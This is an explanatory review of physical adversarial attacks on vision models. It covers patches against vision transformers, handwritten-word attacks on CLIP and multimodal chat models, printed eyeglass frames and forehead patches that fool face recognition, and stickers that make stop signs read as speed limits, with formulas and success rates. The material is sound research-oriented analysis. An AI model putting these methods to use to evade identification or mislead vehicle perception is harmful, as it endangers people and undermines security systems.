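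| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B | ViT-B, 384-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's share of the picture | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| No attack | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| Ordinary gradient attack | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| With the term for the class token's attention | – | 0.1% | 13.1% | 1.9% |

The ordinary attack was already severe, so it is not always necessary to manipulate attention directly. But these figures are another reason not to treat a small gradient as evidence of small influence.

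Gu and colleagues offer evidence that attention causes the weakness. MLP-Mixer, a network that also cuts pictures into tiles but has no attention, was fooled in 31.36% of cases, close to ResNet-50's rate and about half DeiT-small's. When the researchers divided the match scores by a "temperature" above 1 before computing the weights, transformers became harder to fool and lost little ordinary accuracy. In the example above, a temperature of 2 reduces the patch's lead from 10 to 5 and its weight from 99.1% to about 43%.

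### Which networks are easier to fool

Early comparisons found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but they mostly used faint changes to the whole picture. For a strong patch that exactly covers one tile, three studies agree on the opposite ranking:

| Study | Position of the tile | Measure | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Various | Share of correctly classified images fooled | 30.6% | 61.5% (DeiT-small) |
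| Fu and colleagues | Where the model is most sensitive | Accuracy under attack | 24.00% | 6.25% (DeiT-small) |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Top-left corner | Accuracy under attack | 49.0% | 13.1% (DeiT-B) |

The size of the gap depends partly on the patch's position and on how the models were trained. ResNets are less affected by patches near the edges, and Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a central patch might have hurt theirs more. Gu and colleagues trained each pair of models with the same settings because they had found that training details could change the result. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained with one normalisation technique was fooled 51.3% of the time and one trained with two was fooled 71.1%, although both classified about 94% of clean images correctly. Fu and colleagues used models as released, and the gap almost disappeared in their largest pair. The basic attack left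 DeiT-B with 22.12% accuracy and ResNet-152 with 22.64%.

Fu and colleagues also show how the ranking reverses as the change gets weaker. They limited how much each value in one tile could change and measured accuracy again:

| Largest change allowed in the tile | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.16% | 66.83% |
| 32/255 | 35.18% | 45.83% |
| 128/255 | 24.64% | 14.50% |
| No limit | 24.00% | 6.25% |

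Spreading the changed pixels out had a similar effect. The attack changed 0.5% of all pixels, almost exactly the number in one tile. When those pixels had to lie in a single tile, ResNet-50 kept 24.00% accuracy and DeiT-small 7.89%. When they could lie anywhere, ResNet-50 kept 0.16% and DeiT-small 3.57%. The transformer is therefore more vulnerable than the convolutional network to strong, concentrated changes, but less vulnerable to faint or scattered ones.

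The evidence on faint changes is mixed, though. Gu and colleagues also tried a barely visible patch (with a limit printed as 8/225, presumably meaning 8/255), which fooled DeiT-tiny 11.2% of the time and ResNet-18 only 2.9%. Fu and colleagues got the opposite ranking for models of the same two designs, but they attacked the most sensitive tile and did not match how the models were trained. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The reversal may depend on the particular trained models and attack positions rather than apply to transformers in general.

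The two kinds of network also respond differently to damage that is not optimised to fool them. When Gu and colleagues applied noise, blur and similar corruption to 96 of the 196 tiles, ResNet-50 made errors on 18.2% of images and DeiT-small on 7.4%. Attention maps showed that the transformer gave little weight to the corrupted tiles. An attacker can use the same mechanism to make a transformer focus on an adversarial patch and ignore the rest of the image.

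A real patch will seldom line up with the tiles, which weakens the case against transformers in physical settings. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that earlier patches for transformers needed exact alignment. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, moving a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless. Moving it by exactly one tile preserved some of its effect. They called the result "highly effective", but the patch fooled DeiT-tiny in 28% to 29% of cases and DeiT-small in only about 8%. When they computed the patch for a random, unaligned position from the start, it fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time, which is below the 61.5% for an aligned patch but still above ResNet-50's rate.

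Transformers also differ considerably in design. Swin Transformers compute attention only within local windows, and Gu and colleagues found them about as hard to fool with one small patch as convolutional networks. This protection did not hold against larger patches in Dutta and Zhang's tests, where patches covering 14% of the picture fooled Swin models about as reliably as they fooled convolutional networks.

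### Patches that resemble their target

Architecture explains how a region can gain influence, but not what the attacker should put there. Many universal patches look like their target, which is a clue. Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes, beaks and overall shapes in theirs, and describe some as miniature versions of the target class. The search rewarded only a higher score for the target, yet it produced features that people also associate with the object.

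This suggests that a classifier counts such features as evidence for a label even when they don't form a whole object of a sensible size in a sensible place. A small patch of fur with an eye can count towards "tiger cat" even in the corner of a photograph of a lifeboat. This interpretation also fits the earlier observation that a patch for "baseball", which has a distinctive local texture, worked better than one for "volcano".

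If so, an attacker should be able to cause errors with ordinary pictures. *Activation Atlas* (Carter and colleagues, 2019) and *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper and colleagues) tested this by studying which features a network associated with each label. They then used these associations to predict which natural image would cause a particular error when pasted into another photograph. Because such a prediction can fail, it is better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards.

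Transformers also rely on local content even when it is out of place in the image. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) describes training a transformer on images whose patches had been shuffled or individually rotated, which kept the content of each patch but disrupted the arrangement. The paper concludes that the surviving features are useful for classification but make the model less robust.

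Recognisable features cannot fully explain the patch's effect, because the toaster photograph had them too. The search must also have exaggerated those features or added others that people do not recognise. Patches made for one photograph may work differently, since an untargeted attack does not have to imitate anything, and the single-tile patches of Gu and colleagues hardly ever worked on another photograph or another model.

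### Handwritten words

A written word is the clearest example of a recognisable feature that decides a label. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text, lets the user supply possible labels in words and chooses the one whose numerical representation is closest to that of the picture. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some individual units inside CLIP respond to an idea in several forms. One unit responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

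These units make an attack possible without any optimisation. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, a unit associated with finance responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwriting also worked, so the attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper". The Decoder describes an apple that was labelled an "iPod" when someone added a note with that word, and a dog that was labelled a "pizza".

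These examples were selected, so they don't give a success rate. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Nine people photographed everyday objects indoors and outdoors, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The researchers also made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the writing in the colour of the note. Both versions include the note, so any difference in results comes from the word.

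They then had each model choose between the object and the written word. For an image of a clock beside a note reading "taxi", for example, the choices were "clock" and "taxi". Across 99 CLIP-like models, the word lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. They also tested chat models that accept images. The table lists the accuracy of some models from both groups.

| Model | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
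|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 97.76% | 36.61% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large transformer version | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| SigLIP, a later model of the same kind | 99.22% | 81.40% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The two CLIP models chose the written word about two thirds of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the notes pushed the models towards that word rather than just making their answers random. Larger notes caused more errors. The two-choice test probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because the attacker's word is always one of the available answers. A longer list of labels would include more alternatives and might not include the word at all.

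The commercial chat models did much better, though a handwritten note still lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 8 percentage points. The versions tested date from August 2024 and May 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Both LLaVA models process pictures with the large CLIP transformer in the table, yet the bigger one, with 34 billion parameters, reached 84.85%. CLIP's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object in most of these photographs, even though CLIP itself usually scores the label for the written word higher. A larger language model may be better at separating what an object is from what is written beside it, but size does not guarantee a higher score. Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion parameters and scored 71.01%, well below the bigger LLaVA model.

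Westerhoff and colleagues also typed the same words digitally onto the clean copies. On average, CLIP-style models gave the same result for the typed and handwritten versions of about 85% of the photographs. When the results differed, usually only the typed word succeeded, perhaps because it was easier to read. A digital test of this attack is therefore a fairly good guide to the physical one, though it somewhat overestimates the danger. Such close agreement is unusual for localised attacks, but it makes sense here because a word remains the same word when the angle, lighting or printed colour changes a little.

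Architecture matters less for written words than for computed patches, and the ranking is different. Among OpenAI's CLIP models, the transformers averaged 43.63% accuracy with the writing visible and the ResNets 35.76%. Training data had a larger effect. For one transformer design trained by the same method on different datasets, accuracy ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%. One dataset gave 88.72% unfiltered, but only 71.15% after its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to keep the pictures that best matched their captions. CLIP recognises written words, so this filter may have favoured pictures in which the caption's words were visible, and a model trained on such pictures would learn to treat written words as good evidence for a label.

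## Printing and photographing a patch: the eyeglass-frame experiments

A computed patch, unlike a handwritten word, may stop working when a printer or camera shifts its colours slightly. In 2016 two groups tested how much of an attack survives being printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed whole photographs with faint changes, while Sharif and colleagues confined strong changes to printed eyeglass frames.

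### From a colour value to the network's input

Suppose the file for a patch contains a bright green pixel, with values of 0.1 for red, 0.9 for green and 0.2 for blue. Several things happen to that colour before it reaches the network:

1. The printer mixes a few inks. They may not be able to produce such a pure green, in which case a duller one comes out, and even the colours within the printer's range are slightly off.
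2. The paper limits the brightness. White is just bare paper, black ink still reflects some light, and glossy paper can add the pale reflection of a lamp.
3. The light in the room changes all three values. A dim room lowers them together, while a yellowish bulb mostly lowers the blue.
4. The lens spreads each point over its neighbours, so a green dot on black gets darker and the black around it turns slightly green.
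5. The sensor adds random noise and records everything above its maximum as the same value. The camera's software then usually adjusts the colours and compresses the file.
6. The recognition system prepares the picture. For faces, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, list noise removal, alignment and normalisation. The system also shrinks the picture. If a face is 1,120 pixels wide in the photograph and the network takes 224, each input pixel has to stand for 25 camera pixels.

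Some of these errors, such as the printer's colour errors, are much the same every time, so an attacker who owns the printer can measure them in advance and correct for them. The light and the position of the face vary between photographs, so for these the attacker can only look for colours that work under many conditions.

### A change of 1.7 against an error of 22.9

Sharif and colleagues began with stored images and let the attacker change any pixel on the face. Against a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, every attempt succeeded, and the average pixel on the face changed by only 1.7 on the scale from 0 to 255. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the average change the attack made. They concluded that such an attack would probably fail in front of a camera, even if somebody could repaint a face that precisely.

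A change of 100 or 200 is still clearly visible after an error of 23, which is the reason for putting strong changes on an object such as a pair of glasses.

This comparison of single pixels is less decisive than it looks, because a network combines thousands of them. Imagine a classifier that adds up 10,000 values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker who moves every value by 1.7 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 17,000. The printing errors have a typical size of about 45 (the reported standard deviation was 38.22), but they can be positive or negative. If they were independent, they would mostly cancel and shift the score by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 45$, or 4,500, which is too little to undo the attack. Real printing errors are not independent, and blur affects whole groups of pixels at once, so this example shows only that a faint change could survive printing.

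Some altered images still fooled a network after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each page let software crop the pictures. They did not adapt the attack to the camera. The table gives the network's accuracy for two of their methods, each tested on 102 randomly chosen photographs per setting. The one-step method is the fast gradient sign method. The targeted method takes many small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

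| Method and largest change | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, as a file | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16/255 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| One step, 2/255 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Targeted, 2/255 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% |

At 16/255, printing did not reduce the one-step attack's overall success. The targeted attack was far stronger as a file but lost most of its effect on paper. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that methods with many steps find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and are easier to destroy. In a further test that fits this explanation, they used only photographs on which the attack had already succeeded as a file, with at least 80% confidence in the wrong label. With this selection, printing undid 5.1% of the one-step method's successes, down from 12.5%, but 87.5% of the targeted method's,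 up from 72.2%.

They also applied simple distortions in software. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step attacks and fewer than 20% of the targeted ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks made in many steps. The lens, sensor and compression therefore probably disrupt whole-image attacks more than the lighting does.

The two 2016 papers conflict less than they seem to. The average change of 1.7 in the face experiment is close to a limit of 2/255, and at that limit the photographed targeted attack lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. So Sharif and colleagues were probably right about their own faint attack, but other faint changes can survive printing.

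An attacker can do better by including the printer and camera in the search. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) printed the altered images at every step, photographed the page and computed the loss from the photograph. They could not compute a gradient through printing and photographing, so they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file brightens the same pixel in the photograph. Without any attack, the network classified five of six photographs correctly. After twelve steps, with changes of at most 4/255, it classified none correctly, while ordinary PGD with the same limit left three correct after printing. The test used only six photographs, one printer and one phone, but it shows that a faint change can still fool a network after being printed and photographed.

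An attacker confined to a small area needs strong changes even when the attack is purely digital. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) limited the change inside the eyeglass frames to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 and tested the result on stored images. The success rate for dodging, the untargeted goal, fell from 100% to between 37% and 85%, depending on the network. For impersonation, it fell from at least 88% to at most 13%. Raising the limit to 0.47 restored most of the lost success.

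### What the search for the frames optimises

The frames in the 2016 experiment covered about 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image, or roughly 3,300 pixels. To impersonate a person $c_t$, Sharif and colleagues looked for the frame colours $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x+r,\, c_t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, and $x+r$ is one of them with the frames drawn on. The weights were $\kappa_1 = 0.15$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.25$. These values worked, but few alternatives were tried because each search took over four hours on a laptop.

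The first term is the classification loss for the target. Summing it over about 30 photographs favours colours that work despite small differences in pose and expression. For dodging, the attacker instead raises the loss for their own identity. Each round of the search also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time. This is a modest version of EOT.

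The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Along a single row of pixels, a sharp edge from black to white adds 1 to the total variation term, and so does a gradual change in ten equal steps. Ten alternations between black and white add 10. The term therefore mainly discourages rapid alternation, which the lens and the resizing would blur to grey anyway. It also makes the frames look more like something a person might buy.

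The third term is the non-printability score. For one pixel with colour $\hat p$ it multiplies the distances to all the colours in a set $P$ that the printer can produce, and the score for the frames is the sum over their pixels:

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} \lvert \hat p - p \rvert$$

If a printer can produce only black (0, 0, 0) and white (1, 1, 1), a mid-grey pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87, from each. Its score is the product of these distances, 0.75. A dark grey of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is about 0.17 from black and 1.56 from white, so it scores 0.27. Black and white score 0 because each matches a printable colour exactly, which makes one of the distances, and therefore the product, zero.

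To find which colours the printer could produce, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones. The score multiplies a colour's distances from all 30, so a colour at a distance of 0.7 from each scores about 0.00002, while one at a distance of 1.1 scores about 17. If they used the formula as published, the score hardly affects moderate colours and mostly keeps the search away from extreme ones.

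After the search, the attacker applies the colour-correction map, which records the colour that appears on paper for each colour in the file. If a grey of 0.6 in the file prints as 0.5, an attacker who wants 0.5 on paper puts 0.6 in the file.

### Three people wearing the frames

Sharif and colleagues tested the printed frames on themselves. To make networks that recognised their faces, they retrained the last layers of the celebrity network with about 40 photographs per person. One version recognised ten people and the other 143, with accuracies of about 97% on photographs not used in the retraining. They had full access to both networks.

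Three of the authors took part. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 images. The first session, without frames, supplied the photographs for the search, and the networks identified every image from it correctly. The other four sessions covered one attack each. The authors printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real glasses.

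In the table, "accepted" means that the target's probability also passed a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger. An operator might require such a threshold before opening a door.

| Network | Attacker | Dodging | Target | Taken for target | Accepted as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.22% | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
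| 10 people | First author (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The 80% needs a qualification, because the first author did not dodge the smaller network in any image when he wore frames of the normal size. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers guess that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. When he wore larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of about 6%, most of his attempts succeeded.

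The trial shows that printed frames can fool a network through a camera, and can sometimes make it identify the wearer as a particular other person. It provides very little evidence of how often this would happen, because images from one session are nearly identical, so the sample is closer to six impersonation attempts than to a few hundred. Four of the six mostly worked. Even if the six were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 96%.

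The dodging tests also had no control in which people wore ordinary printed frames. The same researchers later found that ordinary frames, added digitally, made two similar networks misidentify people in 7.81% and 26.87% of cases, but made them output a randomly chosen target less than 1% of the time. The successful impersonations are therefore better evidence than the dodging results that the computed colours caused the errors.

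### The same attack three years later

In 2019 Sharif and colleagues repeated the attack as the baseline for a new one. Three of them again wore the eyeglass frames, but they moved their heads further than before, and the four networks they tested had been trained partly on pictures of people in glasses. With the old method, they dodged recognition in 67% of video frames on average and impersonated the target in 31%. Sharif, who had needed the larger eyeglass frames in 2016, dodged recognition in none of his video frames against three of the networks and in 36% against the fourth.

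The new method reached 97% and about 70%. It trains a generator, a network that draws frames, to both fool the recogniser and imitate real designs. The researchers first shifted the colours of those designs into the printer's range, so the generated frames were printable partly because the examples were. They also photographed the attackers wearing 3D-printed glasses with tracking dots, so that the software could fit the pattern to each head position. Because several things changed at once, the gain cannot be credited to any one of them. The impersonation figure is also somewhat inflated, because when a target proved too difficult the researchers drew another at random, up to four targets in all.

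The impersonations that failed did so mostly because many pixels in the frames were close to pure black or pure white and did not print properly. In a statistical analysis of all the photographs, the odds of success with the least printable frames were about a third of the odds with the most printable. This supports the idea behind the non-printability score, but it is only an association. Some targets may have pushed the search towards extreme colours and also been harder to imitate for other reasons.

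To handle varying light, they measured how the printed colours changed as a lamp went from dim to bright, and built this into the search. They did run the attack with and without this step. One subject's dodging success rate under varying light averaged 88% across the four networks with the step and 40% without it. With one person and four networks, the difference could still be chance (p = 0.06).

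Sharif and colleagues also asked 301 people online to tell real frame designs from computed ones. The participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the new method's printed designs and 34% of the 2016 method's. The smoothness term was evidently not enough to make the 2016 frames look ordinary.

### Foreheads, masks and phone screens

Most face-recognition systems now turn each face into a list of numbers and measure its similarity to the list stored for an enrolled person, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two, rather than choosing from a fixed set of people. To dodge such a system, an attacker pushes the similarity below a threshold, and the system may then report no match. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 on physical attacks against these systems. Most used laboratory set-ups, in which researchers photograph the attacker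 and pass the picture to a model or an online service. Only a few tested a complete product, such as a phone's face unlock.

Later attacks use more varied materials. *Adversarial Mask*, described in *Face De-Identification* (2026), prints its pattern on a fabric face mask, and AT3D prints a textured 3D surface that the attacker wears on the face. Others project light onto the skin. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that such attacks often need special equipment or a separate computation for each person.

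*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler object, a paper rectangle printed with a grey, symmetrical pattern and worn on the forehead. The attacker needs only the similarity scores of a model called ArcFace. Starting from a blank patch, the search tries about 32 random soft-edged blobs, keeps the one that lowers the similarity most, and repeats. It occasionally starts over in case it is stuck.

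Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, indoors and in daylight. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, a model that played no part in the search, did so in 92% to 99%. (The paper's own list of limitations describes the test as indoor only, which contradicts its results.)

It is strange that the attack worked better on a model it was not made for, but the digital controls suggest why. On one standard set of faces, a plain grey rectangle defeated ArcFace in 2.3% of cases, and a piece of another person's forehead did so in 5.7%. The same two controls defeated FaceNet in 15.9% and 68.2% of cases, and the computed patch did so in 86.4%. FaceNet seems to fail when almost anything textured covers the forehead. The ArcFace result is therefore more convincing, though Kaznacheev and colleagues report no controls for the filmed test.

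In their experiments, giving up colour did not weaken the attack, even before printing. Allowing the search to use colour lowered digital success against ArcFace from 80.7% to 70.1%, and against FaceNet from 86.4% to 58.2%. In principle, colour can only give the attacker more options, so the search was probably worse at using them.

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya et al., 2026) comes closest to testing the smoothness term, total variation, directly, though it displayed the patches on a phone instead of printing them. Five volunteers held the phone near their mouths in front of a commercial face-recognition camera. The researchers had no access to the camera's model, so they computed the patches on three public ones. The camera failed to identify the person in 56% of trials when the objective included total variation, and in 48% when it didn't.

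The paper's abstract presents dropping the term as an improvement that helps patches transfer to unknown systems, but in the paper's own results, patches made without the term did slightly worse on the camera and on the two other systems tested. Each volunteer had five patches per method, and every published rate is a multiple of 1/25, so the difference may be only two patches out of 25. A screen also has no ink and emits its own light, so the result is weak evidence about patches printed on paper.

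Earlier attacks reached only 24% to 28% on the same camera, though at least one of them had been designed for a fabric mask rather than a phone. Leonenkova and colleagues add that the person was still "correctly detected" with a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but they give no counts. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues had attacked a commercial service, Face++, only with digital images. A dodging rate of about half against a finished product is an advance on that, even with five volunteers, but it does not show that anyone could use the phone to impersonate someone else.

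## Stickers on road signs seen from changing distances and angles

In the 2016 eyeglass experiments, the camera stayed at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows. A camera in a car approaching a stop sign films it from hundreds of feet away down to a few feet, and the scenery behind the sign changes. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for these conditions and tested them from a moving car.

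The study has two versions, which other papers often cite under different names. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) describes most of the tests in detail. The 2018 conference version, by almost the same team listed in a different order, adds household objects and a test with less careful cropping.

### What a moving camera changes

Shortly before the first version appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a change of distance is enough to defeat physical attacks. They printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which corresponds to a few metres for a full-size sign. They then ran YOLO, an object detector that finds and labels the objects in a picture, on the photographs. With one of their attacks, YOLO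 found 29% of the altered signs from 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

Lu and colleagues computed each change for one picture at one size, so they did not test whether an attacker could do better by searching for a change that works at many distances.

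Distance is a problem because it removes detail. Some images in the road-sign dataset that Eykholt's team used are only 6 pixels square, so one pixel covers five inches of a 30-inch stop sign. Angle also matters because the sign and its stickers look half as wide from 60 degrees to the side.

The attack also has to work whether the sign stands in front of trees, sky or a building. A stop sign is plain, with four white letters on flat red, so it has little texture that could hide a change.

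### An average over photographs of the real sign

The team's method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + NPS(M_x \cdot \delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

Here $M_x$ is the mask, which keeps the perturbation on the sign. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the size of the change, and the second is the non-printability score from the eyeglass experiments. The third is the classification loss $J$ for the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, averaged over a set $X^V$ of pictures of the sign.

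Many of those pictures are real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles. Eykholt's team used software to add other variations, such as changes in lighting. The method is related to EOT but does not rely on simulated views alone, which the team suspected would miss some effects of a real camera outdoors.

Real photographs require an extra step, $T_i$, which aligns the perturbation with the sign in picture $i$. If the sign in one photograph is half as large and tilted by ten degrees, $T_i$ shrinks and tilts the perturbation to match. Without this step, each sticker would stay at the same place in the picture and land on different parts of the sign in different photographs.

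The norm penalty sets no upper limit on the size of the change, so it doesn't make this an L-p attack. The penalty is larger for a strong change than for a weak one, but the search will still select the strong change if it lowers the loss enough.

### Finding where the stickers should go

Eykholt's team first tried stickers in the shape of graffiti, so the mask's position came from what would look like vandalism. They suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the label. To find better places, they ran the search twice:

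1. Let the mask cover the whole face of the sign, and use the $L_1$ norm as the penalty.
2. See where the remaining changes are concentrated, and draw rectangles over those areas.
3. Use the rectangles as the new mask and run the search again, now with the $L_2$ norm.
4. Print the whole altered sign at full size, cut out the rectangles, and use what is left of the print as a stencil for placing them on a real sign.

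The $L_1$ norm suits the first run because it pushes a pixel's change towards zero with the same strength however small the change is. A pixel that hardly helps the attack therefore returns to its original value. An $L_2$ penalty's push weakens as the change shrinks, so it would leave weak changes spread over much of the sign.

For the first of the two classifiers, the second run produced solid black and white rectangles. The team then adjusted them by hand. White areas looked too dull on ordinary paper, so the team switched to photo paper. In pictures taken from far away or from the side, resizing mixed the stickers' colours with the surrounding red, so the team made the stickers larger than the search had specified. The reported success rates therefore include the benefit of this trial and error with real cameras.

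### Fifteen views and a few short drives

The team knew of no publicly available classifier for American road signs, so they trained two. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, distinguishes 17 American signs and classified 91% of test pictures correctly. GTSRB\*-CNN distinguishes 43 kinds of sign and was about 95% accurate. The team trained it on a German collection after replacing the German stop signs with American ones. Both networks take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

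For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Five were at 5 feet, from straight ahead to 60 degrees, and the angles narrowed with distance until the last three, at 25, 30 and 40 feet, were all straight ahead. They measured success as

$$\frac{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{f(\mathcal{A}(c)) = y^* \text{ and } f(c) = y\}}{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{f(c) = y\}}$$

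Here $C$ is the set of photographs of the clean sign, $\mathcal{A}(c)$ is the photograph of the altered sign from the same place as $c$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A view counts only if the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly from there. Otherwise, a classifier that fails on every sign at 40 feet would make the attack look better than it is. In these tests both classifiers labelled the clean sign correctly in every view, so every view counted.

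For the drive-by tests, the team fixed a phone camera to a car and started recording about 250 feet from the sign. They drove towards it along a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures that received the attacker's chosen label, which was a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB\*-CNN.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
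|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Abstract stickers (rectangles) | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Abstract stickers (rectangles) | GTSRB\*-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The poster is a full-size print of a stop sign with a weak change over its entire surface, so it looks like a faded sign. Its perfect score is further evidence that faint changes can survive being photographed if they cover enough area and the attacker included many views in the search. But to carry out the attack, someone has to paste a poster over the whole sign.

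The graffiti stickers spelled "LOVE HATE". They failed in five views, all from 5 or 10 feet, and succeeded in every view from 15 feet or more. The rectangles did better, which is consistent with position mattering, though they also differed from the letters in shape and size. Some of the rectangles' successes were narrow. On LISA-CNN the chosen label had an average confidence of 62.4%, and from 5 feet at 45 degrees it beat "stop" by only 37% to 31%. The clean sign's average confidence in the graffiti test was 96.8%.

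In both drive-by tests, the stickers failed to fool the classifier only when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues argue that a correct label is useless by then, because a car needs about 5 feet to stop from 10 miles per hour and 45 feet to stop from 30.

When only the arrow on a right-turn sign was altered, LISA-CNN labelled the sign a stop sign in 11 of 15 views and some other wrong sign in the remaining four. Its confidence never exceeded 52% and was only 13% in one view, so a system that ignored uncertain labels might have discarded many of these errors.

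The conference version tests the method on Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier from earlier experiments. Inception v3 classified a microwave with stickers on it as "phone", the chosen label, in 90% of photographs, and a coffee mug with stickers on it as "cash machine" in 71.4%. These tests were small, but they show that the method does not depend on the team's own small sign classifiers.

### How far the road tests reach

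The team had full access to both sign classifiers and left open whether an attack computed on a substitute model would still work when physically made. They drove slowly on a straight track, kept the sign unobstructed and did not control the lighting. The 84.8% figure is based on 33 frames from two consecutive recordings of one sign, which are much less informative than 33 separate trials would be.

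The team compared the altered signs with clean ones, but not with signs carrying ordinary stickers of the same size. Ordinary stickers might cause some errors by covering part of a sign, but they are unlikely to make the classifier report the attacker's chosen speed limit in nearly every view. The team also claimed that people would take the stickers for vandalism, but left testing this with human observers to later work. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) raises the practical objection that the attacker has to alter every sign individually.

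The most serious limit is that the classifiers never received a whole camera frame. Someone first cropped the sign by hand and resized the result to 32 × 32 pixels to match the pictures used in the search. When the team instead cropped pseudo-randomly, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the abstract stickers' targeted success fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB\*-CNN. The attack evidently benefited from the exact crop but did not depend on it entirely.

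### The objection from object detectors

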